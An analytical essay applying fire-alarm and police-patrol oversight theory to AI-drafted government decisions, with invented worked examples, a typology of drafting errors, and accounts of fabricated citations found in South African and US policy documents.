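# Fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight of AI-drafted decisions

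## Inspection and complaint as two ways to oversee delegated work

Governments delegate most of their decisions. A legislature passes a statute and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules, an agency head leaves individual claims to staff, and a judge may ask a clerk to draft an order. Whoever delegates work still has to find out whether it is sound, and political scientists distinguish two ways of doing that. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer inspects a share of the work on its own initiative, whether or not anyone has complained. For example, an agency might re-check every fiftieth benefit decision. In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer sets up rights and procedures that let others detect and report errors, and acts when they do. An agency might print the right of appeal on each decision letter and review a decision only if someone appeals.

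The distinction between inspection and complaint comes from a 1984 article about the US Congress. It now matters to many more offices, because officials and judges have begun to sign text that an AI system wrote. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) writes that large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can summarise records, draft official letters and turn policy into working instructions for a government, but that they can also fail in opaque ways. The US Department of Transportation has even planned to draft regulations with Gemini, Google's model.

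High volume was a problem years before AI drafting. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* (Gelbach and Marcus, 2018) described Social Security and immigration judges who decide large numbers of cases in short periods. But the time needed to write those decisions limited how many could go out. AI drafting raises that limit, while careful reading takes about as long as before. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor needs twenty minutes to check one decision letter against its file. She can check 120 in a forty-hour week if she does nothing else. If AI drafting lets her office send 600 letters a week, 480 leave without a proper check. In any office whose output grows faster than the time it has for reading, some errors will come to light only after signature, if at all.

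### Review before signature

The obvious response is to make the signing official read everything properly. Many governments have tried something close to this for earlier kinds of automation, and Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that require or recommend it. Green uses "human oversight" narrowly to mean human judgment at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk-assessment tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Twenty of the documents, all of them laws or bills, prohibit or restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation does. Canada's federal government goes further and requires a human to make the final decision when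 a system is high-risk.

Green objects on empirical grounds. These policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the research Green reviewed suggests that they cannot do so reliably. A recurring problem is that people rely too heavily on the algorithm's advice. Green argues that a safeguard that does not work also does harm, because it makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to the junior employee who was supposed to be watching. Green proposes that agencies justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned human check works, and wait for public review and approval before using it. Green does not conclude that governments should remove human oversight or ban the algorithms.

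It is unclear how far this evidence applies to drafting, because it predates AI-drafted decisions and much of it concerns tools that predict something, such as the chance that a defendant will reoffend. A risk score is one number, which a judge can compare with her own impression of the defendant. A draft order runs to pages, and with enough time somebody could check every sentence against the file. Drafts may be easier to review because any mistakes are visible in the text, but they may also be harder, because fluent prose gives a reader no obvious sign of where to look for mistakes and the person signing may never have opened the file. Green's survey cannot settle which effect is larger, but it does remove the presumption that a signature means somebody checked the draft.

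Peterson raises a different worry about review before release. To make AI output defensible, a government has to turn broad legal duties into stable pass-or-fail criteria. Insiders can learn those criteria and revise a submission until it passes. This result comes from a formal model of what a bad-faith government might do with procedures it inherits, so it is a warning about incentives, not an observation of any agency. Still, the mechanism does not seem to need bad faith, since an office that regenerates a draft until it passes a checklist will end up with a draft that passes even if it has other faults.

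Green's own remedy, public approval of a drafting tool, also applies before officials sign any decisions. It may keep bad tools out, but it will not find the wrong figure in one family's benefit letter. Patrols and alarms can find such errors because they apply to decisions that an official has already signed.

### The basic terms

An AI-drafted decision is a rule, memo, order or individual decision that an official adopts after an AI system has written most of its text or reasons. One example is a letter refusing a tenant help with her rent. The tenant is the affected party, a person or organisation whose rights, money or interests the decision changes. If she appeals, the appeal goes to a responder, a body such as a court, agency, tribunal or legislature that receives complaints and has the power to correct the decision.

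Suppose the letter overstates her income and so puts her above the limit. This error is material, meaning that it could have changed the outcome or removed the stated basis for it. A misspelt street name normally is not material. The letter might also cite a case, study or quotation that does not exist. This is a fabricated citation, often called a hallucination when an AI system produced it. It is material if the invented case is the only authority for refusing her, because the refusal then has no stated basis. If the letter also cites four real cases that all support the same point, the decision may well stand without the invented one.

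A false alarm is a complaint about a decision that contains no material error, whether or not the complainant is honest. For example, a tenant raises a false alarm if she believes the office misjudged her but it applied the rules correctly. The responder still has to spend time finding that out.

### The argument of McCubbins and Schwartz

The 1984 article responded to several political scientists who had concluded that members of Congress neglected their duty to watch the executive branch. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite Bibby, Lowi and Ogul for this view and call it a lingering misperception. An unsigned set of graduate-student notes, Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, lists three explanations of the supposed neglect that the article rejected: policy had become too complex for legislators to follow, Congress wanted to keep the bureaucracy out of politics in the public interest, and Congress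 was too decentralised to give any oversight body enough power.

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz replied that the critics had misread a preference for one kind of oversight as a lack of oversight. In *The Bureaucracy*, a lecture for an MIT undergraduate course, Magazinnik breaks the argument into three assumptions and their consequences.

The starting assumption is that Congress can oversee agencies in two ways. Police patrols are centralised, active and direct. Legislators or their staff read documents, commission scientific studies, observe agencies in the field and hold hearings, all of which is expensive. With fire alarms, Congress lets citizens and interest groups do the monitoring by giving them access to information and standing to challenge agency decisions in court, and by making it easier for them to act together. Congress does most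 of its own work under this system once, when it writes the procedures.

McCubbins and Schwartz assume that members of Congress want re-election, and therefore want credit for good things and as little blame as possible for bad ones. They also assume that executive agencies act as agents of Congress, so that a legislator who objects to a decision can do something about it.

They infer from these premises that legislators will prefer alarms. Alarms save legislators time, because a patrol spends most of its hours on sound work or on faults that no constituent cares about, whereas a complaint identifies a problem that someone cares about, and the complainant has already done the monitoring. Legislators also earn a voter's gratitude when they fix a wrong the voter reported, but earn none for confirming that an agency did its job. Alarms have wider coverage too, since a patrol looks only at a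 sample, while a complaint can come from anywhere that a decision hurts someone. Wikisum gives a fourth reason, which is that Congress often writes its goals so vaguely that an inspector could not tell whether an agency had violated them until somebody objected.

If this is right, Congress will not neglect oversight, because alarms make it easy and politically rewarding. Magazinnik states the conclusion strongly, saying that the bureaucracy is highly accountable to Congress, and in a democratic way.

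Ten years later, McCubbins returned to the subject with a more cautious view. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, start from what a legislator can know. She can monitor the bureaucrat directly, but this takes time and defeats part of the purpose of delegating. She can ask the bureaucrat, who has the information but may prefer to keep it. Or she can listen to an informed third party, which takes little effort, but that person may have reasons to mislead her. (Lupia and McCubbins count the bureaucrat's own report as a kind of fire alarm, while the definition at the head of this section covers only reports by others.) They argue that a legislator can learn from such reports if she knows enough about the motives of the person reporting, and that well-designed institutions can shape those motives. They work this out in a formal model in which the legislator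 may use a patrol, an alarm, both or neither.

The 1984 argument explains what a legislator would choose, but a preference for alarms does not show that alarms correct more errors. Legislators prefer alarms partly because they can claim credit for responding to complaints, and a mistake that nobody notices loses a legislator no votes, however much damage it does. These motives also don't fully apply to the offices that now sign AI-drafted text. A judge who hears an appeal is not supposed to be looking for votes, and an agency that receives a complaint about its own letter may have more to lose than to gain by agreeing with it. Magazinnik contrasts the article with Rachel Potter's later book, *Bending the Rules*, in which agencies are much less passive than McCubbins and Schwartz made them. In Potter's account, agencies move first and can use procedure to constrain themselves in ways that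 suit them. An agency that adopts a drafting tool often has a say in how its letters explain decisions, and so in how effective complaints can be.

AI drafting also changes how deterrence works. Cameron and Gordon (2021) note in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* that the prospect of an alarm may by itself keep bureaucrats in line, which would make the system worth having even if few people complained. When AI writes the drafts, that prospect can influence only the people who choose the tool, supervise it and sign what it produces. If they have no time to read the drafts, fear of complaints will not improve what the tool writes.

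### What the argument assumes about the work

Fire alarms work only if somebody feels the harm, can trace it to a decision, and finds a responder who will listen. McCubbins and Schwartz had agencies and organised interests in mind, and for those the assumptions are fairly plausible. Hall and Miler (2008) read their article as claiming that disaffected interests will "invariably" sound the alarm. The following sections discuss whether the assumptions also hold for AI-drafted text. The evidence so far comes from human-written decisions, and even there each assumption holds only some of the time.

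Oversight by complaint depends on people noticing that they have been harmed. Cameron and Gordon describe Canice Prendergast's analysis of agencies that hand out services and benefits. Clients who are wrongly refused complain, but those who are wrongly paid keep quiet, much as students protest an unexpectedly low grade from a teaching assistant but never an unexpectedly high one. An agency that hears only from the refused therefore learns about wrongful refusals but not wrongful payments. Complaints are also likely to miss a decision that reaches the right result for an invented reason, since the person who receives it has lost nothing that she can see.

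Tracing the harm to a decision takes information. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how third parties might audit AI systems, finds that reporting by outsiders works best when they are well informed. It cites an analysis in which complaints about nursing homes predicted the homes' performance at later inspections. That is encouraging for fire-alarm oversight, though nursing homes are a favourable case, because residents and their families see the care every day. The tenant who receives a rent decision similarly knows her own income better than the office does, but she is much less able to judge a legal citation in the decision. Collecting complaints can sometimes make up for what each complainant lacks. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, collects reports of adverse events and flags products with repeated complaints for a second look, so no single patient has to prove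 that the drug was at fault.

After someone complains, a legislator still has to respond, and political scientists know less about this step than the confident 1984 argument suggests. Hall and Miler observe that scholars had studied the procedures for controlling agencies at length but knew far less about when individual legislators step in. Bellodi, in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, has since examined 13 million public comments on proposed agency rules and finds that members of Congress respond to them selectively. Congressional attention does seem to matter, since Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do, though he judges Congress poorly designed to provide them.

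Responders can also have good reasons to ignore alarms. Cameron and Gordon report a model of appeals courts by Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec in which a dissenting judge acts as the alarm for the Supreme Court. If her views are too extreme, she dissents over deviations that the higher court would let pass, and it learns to ignore her. Cameron and Gordon's own work, on voters and election challengers, adds that an alarm is useful only if the listener can verify it with almost no effort, a condition that applies well beyond elections. By that standard, a complaint that a cited case does not exist is close to ideal, because a clerk with access to a legal database can settle it in minutes, while a complaint that an agency weighed the evidence badly may take days.

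Courts also cannot easily look harder in the areas where mistakes are most common. *Auditing Executive Discretion* points out that judges routinely apply the same degree of deference to every case in a class. Where deference is strong, some officials will leave their errors uncorrected. The article instead proposes a kind of patrol, modelled on how courts handle some class actions and government fraud cases. This would mean drawing a sample of decisions and examining those closely, without waiting for anyone to object.

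## How much error each method corrects

A complaint corrects a wrong decision only if the affected party notices the error, complains about it and persuades the responder. Multiplying the rates for these steps gives the share of wrong decisions that complaints correct:

share corrected by complaints = v × c × r

Here v is the share of wrong decisions in which the affected party notices the error, c is the share of those people who complain, and r is the share of their complaints that lead the responder to correct the decision. A decision is "wrong" if it contains a material error.

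Inspection has a similar chain:

share corrected by inspection = s × d × f

In this formula, s is the share of decisions that the overseer samples, d is the share of errors in those decisions that the inspector finds (the detection rate), and f is the share of the errors found that the office then corrects.

Because the terms multiply, one small term keeps the product small. If only one in ten people who notice an error complains, complaints correct at most 10% of wrong decisions, even if everyone notices errors and the responder always fixes them. An overseer can increase inspection directly by sampling more files, but she can only encourage more tenants to appeal, perhaps by sending a clearer letter.

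### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. An office issues 100,000 benefit decisions a year, and 5,000 of them (5%) are wrong, each costing the recipient money. Half of these recipients notice the error (v = 0.5), a tenth of those who notice complain (c = 0.1), and the responder corrects 60% of the wrong decisions they complain about (r = 0.6). Complaints therefore correct 3% of the wrong decisions (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03), or 150. The office also inspects 2% of its decisions (s = 0.02), its inspectors find 70% of the errors in them (d = 0.7), and it fixes every error they find (f = 1). Inspection therefore corrects 1.4% of the wrong decisions (0.02 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.014), or 70.

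Complaints also take less work per correction here. The wrong decisions produce 250 sound complaints. If another 150 people raise false alarms, the responder opens 400 files and corrects 150 decisions, more than one in three. The inspectors open 2,000 files and correct 70, about one in 29. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argues that Congress sensibly prefers alarms because of this kind of saving. But hearing an appeal may take longer than reading a file, which would narrow the gap.

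The ranking reverses if only 4% of those who notice complain, instead of 10%, because complaints then correct 60 decisions, fewer than inspection does. The formulas also count errors, not harm. People probably complain more about large losses than small ones, so the 150 corrections might return well over 3% of the money that recipients lost.

Now suppose that 40% of the errors favour the recipient, who does not complain. Only 3,000 wrong decisions can then lead to a complaint, and complaints correct 90 of them. Inspection still corrects 70, because the inspectors choose files without regard to who gained from the mistake. About 28 of those 70 would be overpayments, which complaints would not correct.

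### Ten times the volume

Suppose again that every error hurts the recipient, but that cheap drafting lets the office issue 1,000,000 decisions a year, with the same error rate and the same staff to handle complaints. If people complain as readily as before, the 50,000 wrong decisions lead to 2,500 sound complaints, and the office also receives 1,500 false alarms. The responder can still handle only 400 complaints a year. If it takes them in the order they arrive, about 250 will be sound and it will correct 150 decisions, as before. Those corrections now cover 0.3% of the wrong decisions instead of 3%. In the formula, r has fallen from 0.6 to 0.06, although the responder handles as many complaints as before and handles them just as well.

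AI drafting might also lower the error rate, but the rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.5% to keep the number of wrong decisions at 5,000.

Inspection is no better at correcting errors if the office keeps its sample at 2,000 files. The inspectors still find 70 errors, now 0.14% of the total.

| Invented case | Wrong decisions | Corrections from complaints | Corrections from inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
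| Every error hurts the recipient | 5,000 | 150 (3%) | 70 (1.4%) |
| 40% of errors favour the recipient | 5,000 | 90 (1.8%) | 70 (1.4%) |
| Ten times the volume, same staff | 50,000 | 150 (0.3%) | 70 (0.14%) |

The sample is still useful for measuring the error rate. The inspectors find errors in 3.5% of the files they read. If the office knows that they catch 70% of errors, it can divide 3.5% by 0.7 to estimate that 5% of decisions are wrong. The precision of that estimate depends almost entirely on how many files the inspectors read, so 2,000 files measure the error rate in a million decisions about as well as in 100,000. The office can't estimate the error rate from the number of successful complaints alone. In the original example, there would also be 150 corrections if only 2,500 decisions were wrong and people were twice as likely to complain.

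The responder would correct more errors if it could identify the sound complaints before opening the files. If all 400 were sound, it would correct 240 decisions instead of 150. That is still under 0.5% of the errors, but it is a large gain for no extra staff. Achieving it depends on knowing which complainants to believe.

### When an overseer can believe a complaint

Political scientists worked on this problem well before AI drafting. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) object that earlier scholars simply assumed either that expert bureaucrats would mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision meant giving it up, or that oversight would prevent this. They wanted to derive the conditions under which each assumption holds.

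Lupia and McCubbins's *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* models policies as points on a line from 0 to 1. An agency proposes to replace an existing policy, and a legislator wants whichever policy is closer to her ideal point. She knows where the existing policy lies but may not know where the proposal does. An informant claims that the proposal is either better or worse for her. An outside verifier then reveals the truth with some probability, and an informant who has lied incurs a penalty. The legislator may also spend resources to investigate before she accepts or rejects the proposal.

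Four things can help the overseer learn from others: a penalty for lying, a visible action that took somebody effort or resources, an informant with interests like hers, and a chance that claims will be verified. Apart from a few extreme cases, none of these is necessary or sufficient. If all four are missing, she learns nothing from the alarm, and if investigating also takes too many resources, she has in effect abdicated.

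Penalties for lying stop lies about small policy changes before they stop lies about large ones. In an invented example, the existing policy is at 0.6 and the legislator's ideal is at 0.3. A lie carries a penalty of 0.5 on the same scale and a 20% chance of exposure, so the expected penalty is 0.1. An informant can gain at most the distance between the two policies by lying, so he will not lie about a proposal within 0.1 of the existing policy. If he says "better", the legislator can rule out positions between 0.6 and 0.7. But she cannot rule out 0.9, because an informant who badly wanted that policy would risk the penalty.

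This is awkward for benefit decisions, where a tenant facing eviction has a lot to gain from an unfounded appeal. She may also be honestly mistaken, and a penalty for lying doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Charging everyone whose complaint fails would penalize some people with sound complaints, because responders make mistakes too. In the original example, the responder rejects 100 of the 250 sound complaints along with the 150 false alarms, so two in five of the people charged would have been right. Lupia and McCubbins want to penalize people for lying rather than for losing, and they admit that liars may be difficult to catch.

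In their model, the agency takes the costly action. If it costs the agency 0.05 to propose a policy, a legislator who sees a proposal can infer that it lies more than 0.05 from the existing policy, since a smaller change would not have been worth the effort. Congress makes proposals take effort through the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to announce a rule, take comments on it and keep a paper trail. If AI drafting reduces that work, the inference becomes weaker, because a long proposal is then poor evidence that the agency thought the change was worth months of staff time. Much the same applies to complaints, since a letter that took a weekend to write is better evidence that the writer cared than one that took a minute.

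Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, doubts that shared interests, the simplest reason to believe an informant, are common in regulation. Lupia and McCubbins illustrate their model with a group that wants exactly what Congress wants. Bawn replies that the groups that sound alarms are the winners and losers from a decision, and that their preferences are usually more extreme than those of Congress or the agency, which both have to balance several constituencies. Congress generally knows this, and has a clearer idea of what the Sierra Club or the National Coal Association wants on air quality than of what current policy is achieving.

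Even when the informants on both sides are extreme, a legislator can set them against each other. Lupia and McCubbins argue that a group with a reputation to protect will tell the truth if an adversary is ready to expose its lies, and that this should work best on issues that matter to many informed interests, such as an air-quality rule. When a letter refuses one tenant help with her rent, there is usually nobody outside the office who both knows the file and wants the refusal to stand, so the responder has to verify the tenant's complaint.

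Checking takes time, which the model leaves out. In the model, the legislator hears one message about one proposal. After the tenfold growth in the invented example, the responder can check only one complaint in ten. If checking is the only way to expose a lie, the expected penalty for lying also falls to a tenth of what it would be if the responder checked every complaint.

### Complaints that all point the same way

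Even honest complaints can mislead an overseer if they come from only one side. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, analyse an overseer who relies on the media, interest groups and constituents for information and may intervene in response. If that information is lopsided, her rules for intervening become lopsided too, and the agency's decisions end up biased and inconsistent. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, reach a similar conclusion for an overseer who has only simple instruments and whose information is too coarse for the complexity of what the agency regulates.

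Both problems could arise in a benefit office. In the version of the example where 3,000 errors hurt recipients and 2,000 favour them, the office might respond to complaints by resolving doubtful cases in the applicant's favour. If wrongful refusals then fell to 2,000 and wrongful payments rose to 4,000, sound complaints would drop by a third, from 150 to 100 a year, while total errors would rise from 5,000 to 6,000. An overseer who counted complaints would conclude that the office had improved. She might be right if a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful payment, but she would have made that trade without knowing it. A random sample of decisions would show both the fall in wrongful refusals and the rise in wrongful payments.

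Imprecise complaints are more of a problem if a drafting tool wrote the letter. A tenant can report that her award looks wrong, but she usually cannot say whether the tool misread a payslip or applied last year's income limit, and the office would fix those two faults differently.

### Leaving oversight to others

Agencies often answer to several overseers, each of whom may wait for another to act. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two legislators or committees that oversee one agency. Either can pay for an audit, which succeeds with a fixed probability, and both learn whatever it finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit costs 8, succeeds 70% of the time, and is worth 10 to each committee if it succeeds. A committee that audits alone expects to gain 7 and pay 8, so neither does it, even though the two together would expect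 to gain 14 for the same cost of 8.

The two committees want the same thing from the agency, so disagreement does not explain the result. Gailmard applies the argument to any oversight that uses up a legislator's resources, including following up alarms. But a committee may also win publicity that it does not have to share by attacking waste, and for some combinations of the resources oversight uses and the benefits it brings, the committees do as much oversight as they jointly should. Gailmard suggests that this reconciles the scholars who thought Congress neglected oversight with McCubbins and Schwartz, since both outcomes can occur in one model.

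Better inspection tools can make matters worse. Suppose two committees can each run an audit that costs 2 and finds the problem 70% of the time. A second audit raises the chance of finding the problem from 70% to 91%, which is worth 2.1 to the committee that runs it, so both committees audit. If each audit's success rate rises to 75%, the second audit is worth just under 1.9, so one committee stops. The chance of finding the problem then falls from 91% to 75%, and the committees are worse off in total. In this example, that happens only if an audit costs between about 1.9 and 2.1, so the possibility is worth watching for but is not a reason to refuse better tools.

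People with something to complain about are also tempted to leave the effort to others. Cameron and Gordon note that uninformed voters can free-ride on the effort of voters who inform themselves about politicians. An error in a rule that costs each of 50,000 households a few dollars may therefore draw no complaints. In the formula for complaints, c is then close to zero even though the total loss is large.

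### What Congress does in practice

Evidence on Congress, all of it about human-written policy, suggests that it does more than wait for complaints. MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, cite Balla and Deering (2013), among others, as evidence that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies. That spending does not show how Congress divides its effort between patrols and alarms, because committees also hold hearings in response to alarms. For example, the House Energy and Commerce Committee opened an investigation after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Oversight after the spill revealed that the Minerals Management Service had failed to balance raising revenue against safety and the environment, and a new law reorganised the agency.

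MacDonald and McGrath counted oversight hearings in both chambers from 1946 to 2010. Earlier work had attributed surges in oversight to conflict between Congress and a president of the other party. MacDonald and McGrath find just as many hearings when a party that already held Congress has newly won the presidency, and they argue that committees use those hearings to undo the previous president's policies. In data for 1999 to 2011, committees in such periods concentrated on agencies ideologically close to them. Neither pattern would reliably lead a committee to the agencies that make the most errors.

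Alarms also reach Congress unevenly. Bellodi finds that members are more likely to criticise an agency on social media, question it privately or summon its officials when large numbers of people or groups from their own districts oppose a proposed rule. A tenant who receives one wrong letter can hardly create that pressure. For the tenant, r depends on whether either the agency or a tribunal will look at the file.

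### Deterrence

Officials might also check their drafts more carefully if they expect an inspection or a complaint. Lupia and McCubbins reason that bureaucrats prefer actions that nobody will reverse, so they have more reason to make good proposals when legislators become more likely to reverse harmful ones and less likely to reverse good ones. Careful checking would not help an official avoid reversal if the responder overturned sound decisions as often as unsound ones.

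The threat of correction also has to outweigh the time an official spends checking the AI-drafted letters she signs. Suppose again that a proper check takes twenty minutes and catches every error. In the original example, 5% of drafts are wrong, and complaints and inspection together correct about 4.4% of the wrong decisions. An unchecked draft therefore has a 0.05 × 0.044 chance of being corrected later, or about one in 450. She has to check about 450 drafts to avoid one correction, which takes roughly 150 hours. If she cares only about her own convenience, she will do this only if a single correction causes her more trouble than 150 hours of reading. After the tenfold growth in volume, the figure is 1,500 hours. Many officials check because they care about the applicant, but the threat of correction gives them very little additional reason to do so.

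Preventing errors is much more worthwhile for whoever chooses and configures the drafting tool, because one fix to the tool changes every later letter. Suppose that 400 hours of testing would halve the error rate. In the original example, the office would then have about 110 fewer corrections to make a year, so the testing would save more time than it takes within a year if each correction takes around four hours. Reopening a file, answering the recipient and issuing a new decision could easily take that long. Deterrence is therefore more plausible if the people who control the tool bear the burden of corrections and somebody tells them which errors came up.

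They also have to believe that the overseer can act. Cook and Fortunato argue that killings by US police often go unreported partly because the legislatures responsible for police have little capacity to oversee them, and that better-resourced state legislatures may bring about more transparency. They are writing about data reporting rather than decision drafting, but the same reasoning applies. An office has less to fear from complaints if it knows the responder can open only one in ten.

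Officials can also respond to the threat in unhelpful ways. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models otherwise public-spirited bureaucrats who want to avoid criticism, so they make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and mistakes hidden from the public. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles Police Department as its example, describes a choice between internal overseers who are biased against the people an agency serves and external monitoring that makes officials worry too much about being investigated. A drafting tool could make criticism easier to avoid, because an office could have it write refusals too vague for recipients to dispute. This would lower v and c and leave the errors uncorrected.

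Random inspection gives officials less room for this, because they cannot predict which files an inspector will draw, and vague wording does not help them if the inspector reads the whole file. If inspectors open 2,000 files in a million, an official who signs 600 letters a week would have about one inspected each week and an error found about twice a year. Those findings could change how she reads drafts if they came up in her appraisal, but they would hardly matter to her if they only went into an annual error rate.

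## Which drafting errors affected people can and cannot detect

In the invented example, affected people notice half of all errors (v = 0.5). In a real office, that share depends on what kinds of errors the drafts contain and who gets to read them.

### Seven types of error

Drafting errors can be sorted into seven types by what a reader needs to detect them. The simplest is a wrong fact about the reader's own case. If a letter gives a tenant's monthly income as $2,400 and she earns $1,900, she needs only the letter and a payslip to see the mistake. Few other people could detect it, because few know her income.

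Readers can detect a fabricated citation by searching for the source. South Africa's draft national AI policy, published for comment in April 2026, cited an article by Burman and Sewpersadh in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*. The journal exists, but its managing editor denied ever publishing the article, according to News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026). A reader with no knowledge of philosophy or AI policy could discover this by looking for the article, failing to find it, and perhaps emailing the editor.

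A misstated source takes more work to detect than a nonexistent one, because a search for it turns up a real paper. In May 2025 the Trump administration released the MAHA ("Make America Healthy Again") report on chronic illness in children. It cited a study by Mariana Figueiro as evidence about screen time and children's sleep. Figueiro objected, in NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*, that her study was of college students. Somebody who looked up the paper would have had to read it to see the problem. A researcher whose study is misstated can spot the error at a glance, but only if she comes across the report or a journalist contacts her.

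Every sentence in a document can be true even when the document leaves something out. Suppose an asylum applicant says in her interview that police twice searched her brother's house for her, and an AI-written summary omits this. Readers can detect the omission only if they were at the interview or read the transcript. A memo can also omit options. A minister who is offered three ways to shorten a waiting list can't tell from the memo that there was a fourth.

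Recipients seldom report errors in their own favour, so someone else has to object, and that person needs an opposing interest and access to the document. For example, if a planning permit records a five-metre extension as three metres, the homeowner benefits, but a neighbour who loses light can complain if the permit is public. Nobody is in a similar position to object when a rent subsidy is overpaid.

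Some errors are visible only as a pattern across many cases. For example, a tool might leave out important answers twice as often when the applicant spoke through an interpreter. Each applicant sees only their own decision, which looks like any other refusal. A law centre with hundreds of clients might suspect something, but it mostly meets people who were refused. Confirming the pattern requires the results for a large group of applicants, including those who never complained.

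In the remaining type of error, the stated reasons are not the real ones. An official who wants to refuse a grant because the budget has run out can ask a tool for a letter that refuses it for missing paperwork. If some paperwork is missing, every statement in the letter will be accurate. The applicant may guess the truth, but to prove it she needs a colleague of the official who is willing to talk, or a record such as the official's instructions to the tool. Officials could always invent pretexts, but they used to have to write them themselves.

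### Who reads the document

Anyone can read a published rule or a public report. A letter normally reaches one person and perhaps her adviser, while a memo or case summary stays inside the office. The table shows who could plausibly notice each type of error in each kind of document. Its entries are judgments about who has the necessary access and knowledge, and nobody has measured how often these people notice errors.

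| Error | Published rule | Public report | Letter to one person | Internal memo or case summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact about a person's case | Seldom arises | Seldom arises | The recipient | An official who checks the file |
| Fabricated citation | Anyone who searches for it | Anyone who searches for it | The recipient or an adviser, by searching | An official who searches for it |
| Misstated source | The source's author, or a specialist who reads it | The source's author, or a specialist who reads it | An adviser who reads the source | An official who reads the source |
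| Omitted evidence or option | Specialists, and groups that supplied the evidence | Specialists | The recipient, if she supplied the evidence and the letter is detailed | An official who reads the whole file |
| Error in the reader's favour | Opponents of those who gain | Opponents of those who gain | Hardly anyone who would object | An official who checks the file |
| Pattern across cases | Researchers who have data on outcomes | Researchers who compare many reports | Nobody, from a single letter | A reviewer who compares many files |
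| Stated reasons not the real ones | Insiders | Insiders | Insiders | Insiders |

Everyone in the last column works for the government. The official who reads an AI-written memo relies on it and is also the only person who can question it. Suppose the minister picks one of the three options in her memo and announces why it is better than the other two. Her opponents can attack that reasoning, but they cannot know that a drafting tool dropped a fourth option. If they propose the fourth option, she may well assume that her staff considered and rejected it. Memos sometimes come out later through a lawsuit or a freedom-of-information request, but somebody has to know what to ask for.

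### Fabricated sources that outsiders caught

Between May 2025 and April 2026, outsiders exposed false references in official documents in South Africa, the United States, Australia, Canada and the European Union.

In *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*, McCrindle describes how he learned of false sources in South Africa's draft AI policy. He directs Article One, a group that promotes public participation in government, and had asked the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, for more time to comment on the draft. Days later, somebody told him that its reference list named a journal that does not exist. He went through the list and identified six sources that seemed fabricated. When the minister's office would not commit to an extension, he wrote back to report the six sources and argue that the public now needed extra time to verify the rest.

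News24 reviewed all 67 references, asked journal editors about the suspicious ones, and had an economic historian recheck three. It concluded that at least six were fictitious but could not determine the exact number. The department first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that the false sources affected three of the policy's six pillars. One of them, a supposed 2024 article by Müller Schmidt, supported the policy's way of classifying high-risk AI.

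Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, a day after News24 published its findings, and said that somebody had probably included AI-generated citations without checking them. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the department's own checks had caught nothing before then. The department suspended two officials, who acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it. Its director-general linked the false references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish, but she did not confirm that they came from it. If they did, a reviewer who compared the draft with its source material would have found that the references matched exactly. The department plans to publish a new draft in January 2027.

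The case also led to a police-patrol inspection elsewhere. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs found fabricated sources in its own white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, and suspended two more officials. According to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026), it also arranged a review of every policy document it had produced since 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT was released.

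In the American case, the supposed authors could settle whether the cited papers were real. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, found that seven of the MAHA report's more than 500 cited sources did not appear to exist. Its reporters searched for titles, looked through journals' tables of contents and wrote to the researchers named. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes replied that she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that carried her name. A search for the exact title of a paper on asthma drugs led only to the MAHA report. The Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, counted 522 footnotes, of which at least 37 appeared more than once. Some web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's tools leave. The head of one non-profit noticed that the report credited his organisation's fact sheet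 to two government departments.

The White House called the problems "formatting issues", and the health department said the report's substance was unchanged. Officials began correcting the online version the same day. NOTUS then found that they had changed at least 18 citations and replaced all seven nonexistent sources, but that some replacements did not support the text. For the claim that therapy works better than medication for children, the new source was an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who pointed out that it covered only adults. For the claim about asthma drugs, officials substituted a real study by Harold Farber, the supposed first author of the fabricated one. Farber had already warned NOTUS against drawing national conclusions from that study, which covered one health-insurance programme in Texas. In these cases, officials responded to the complaint by replacing fabricated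 citations with misstated sources, which are harder to detect.

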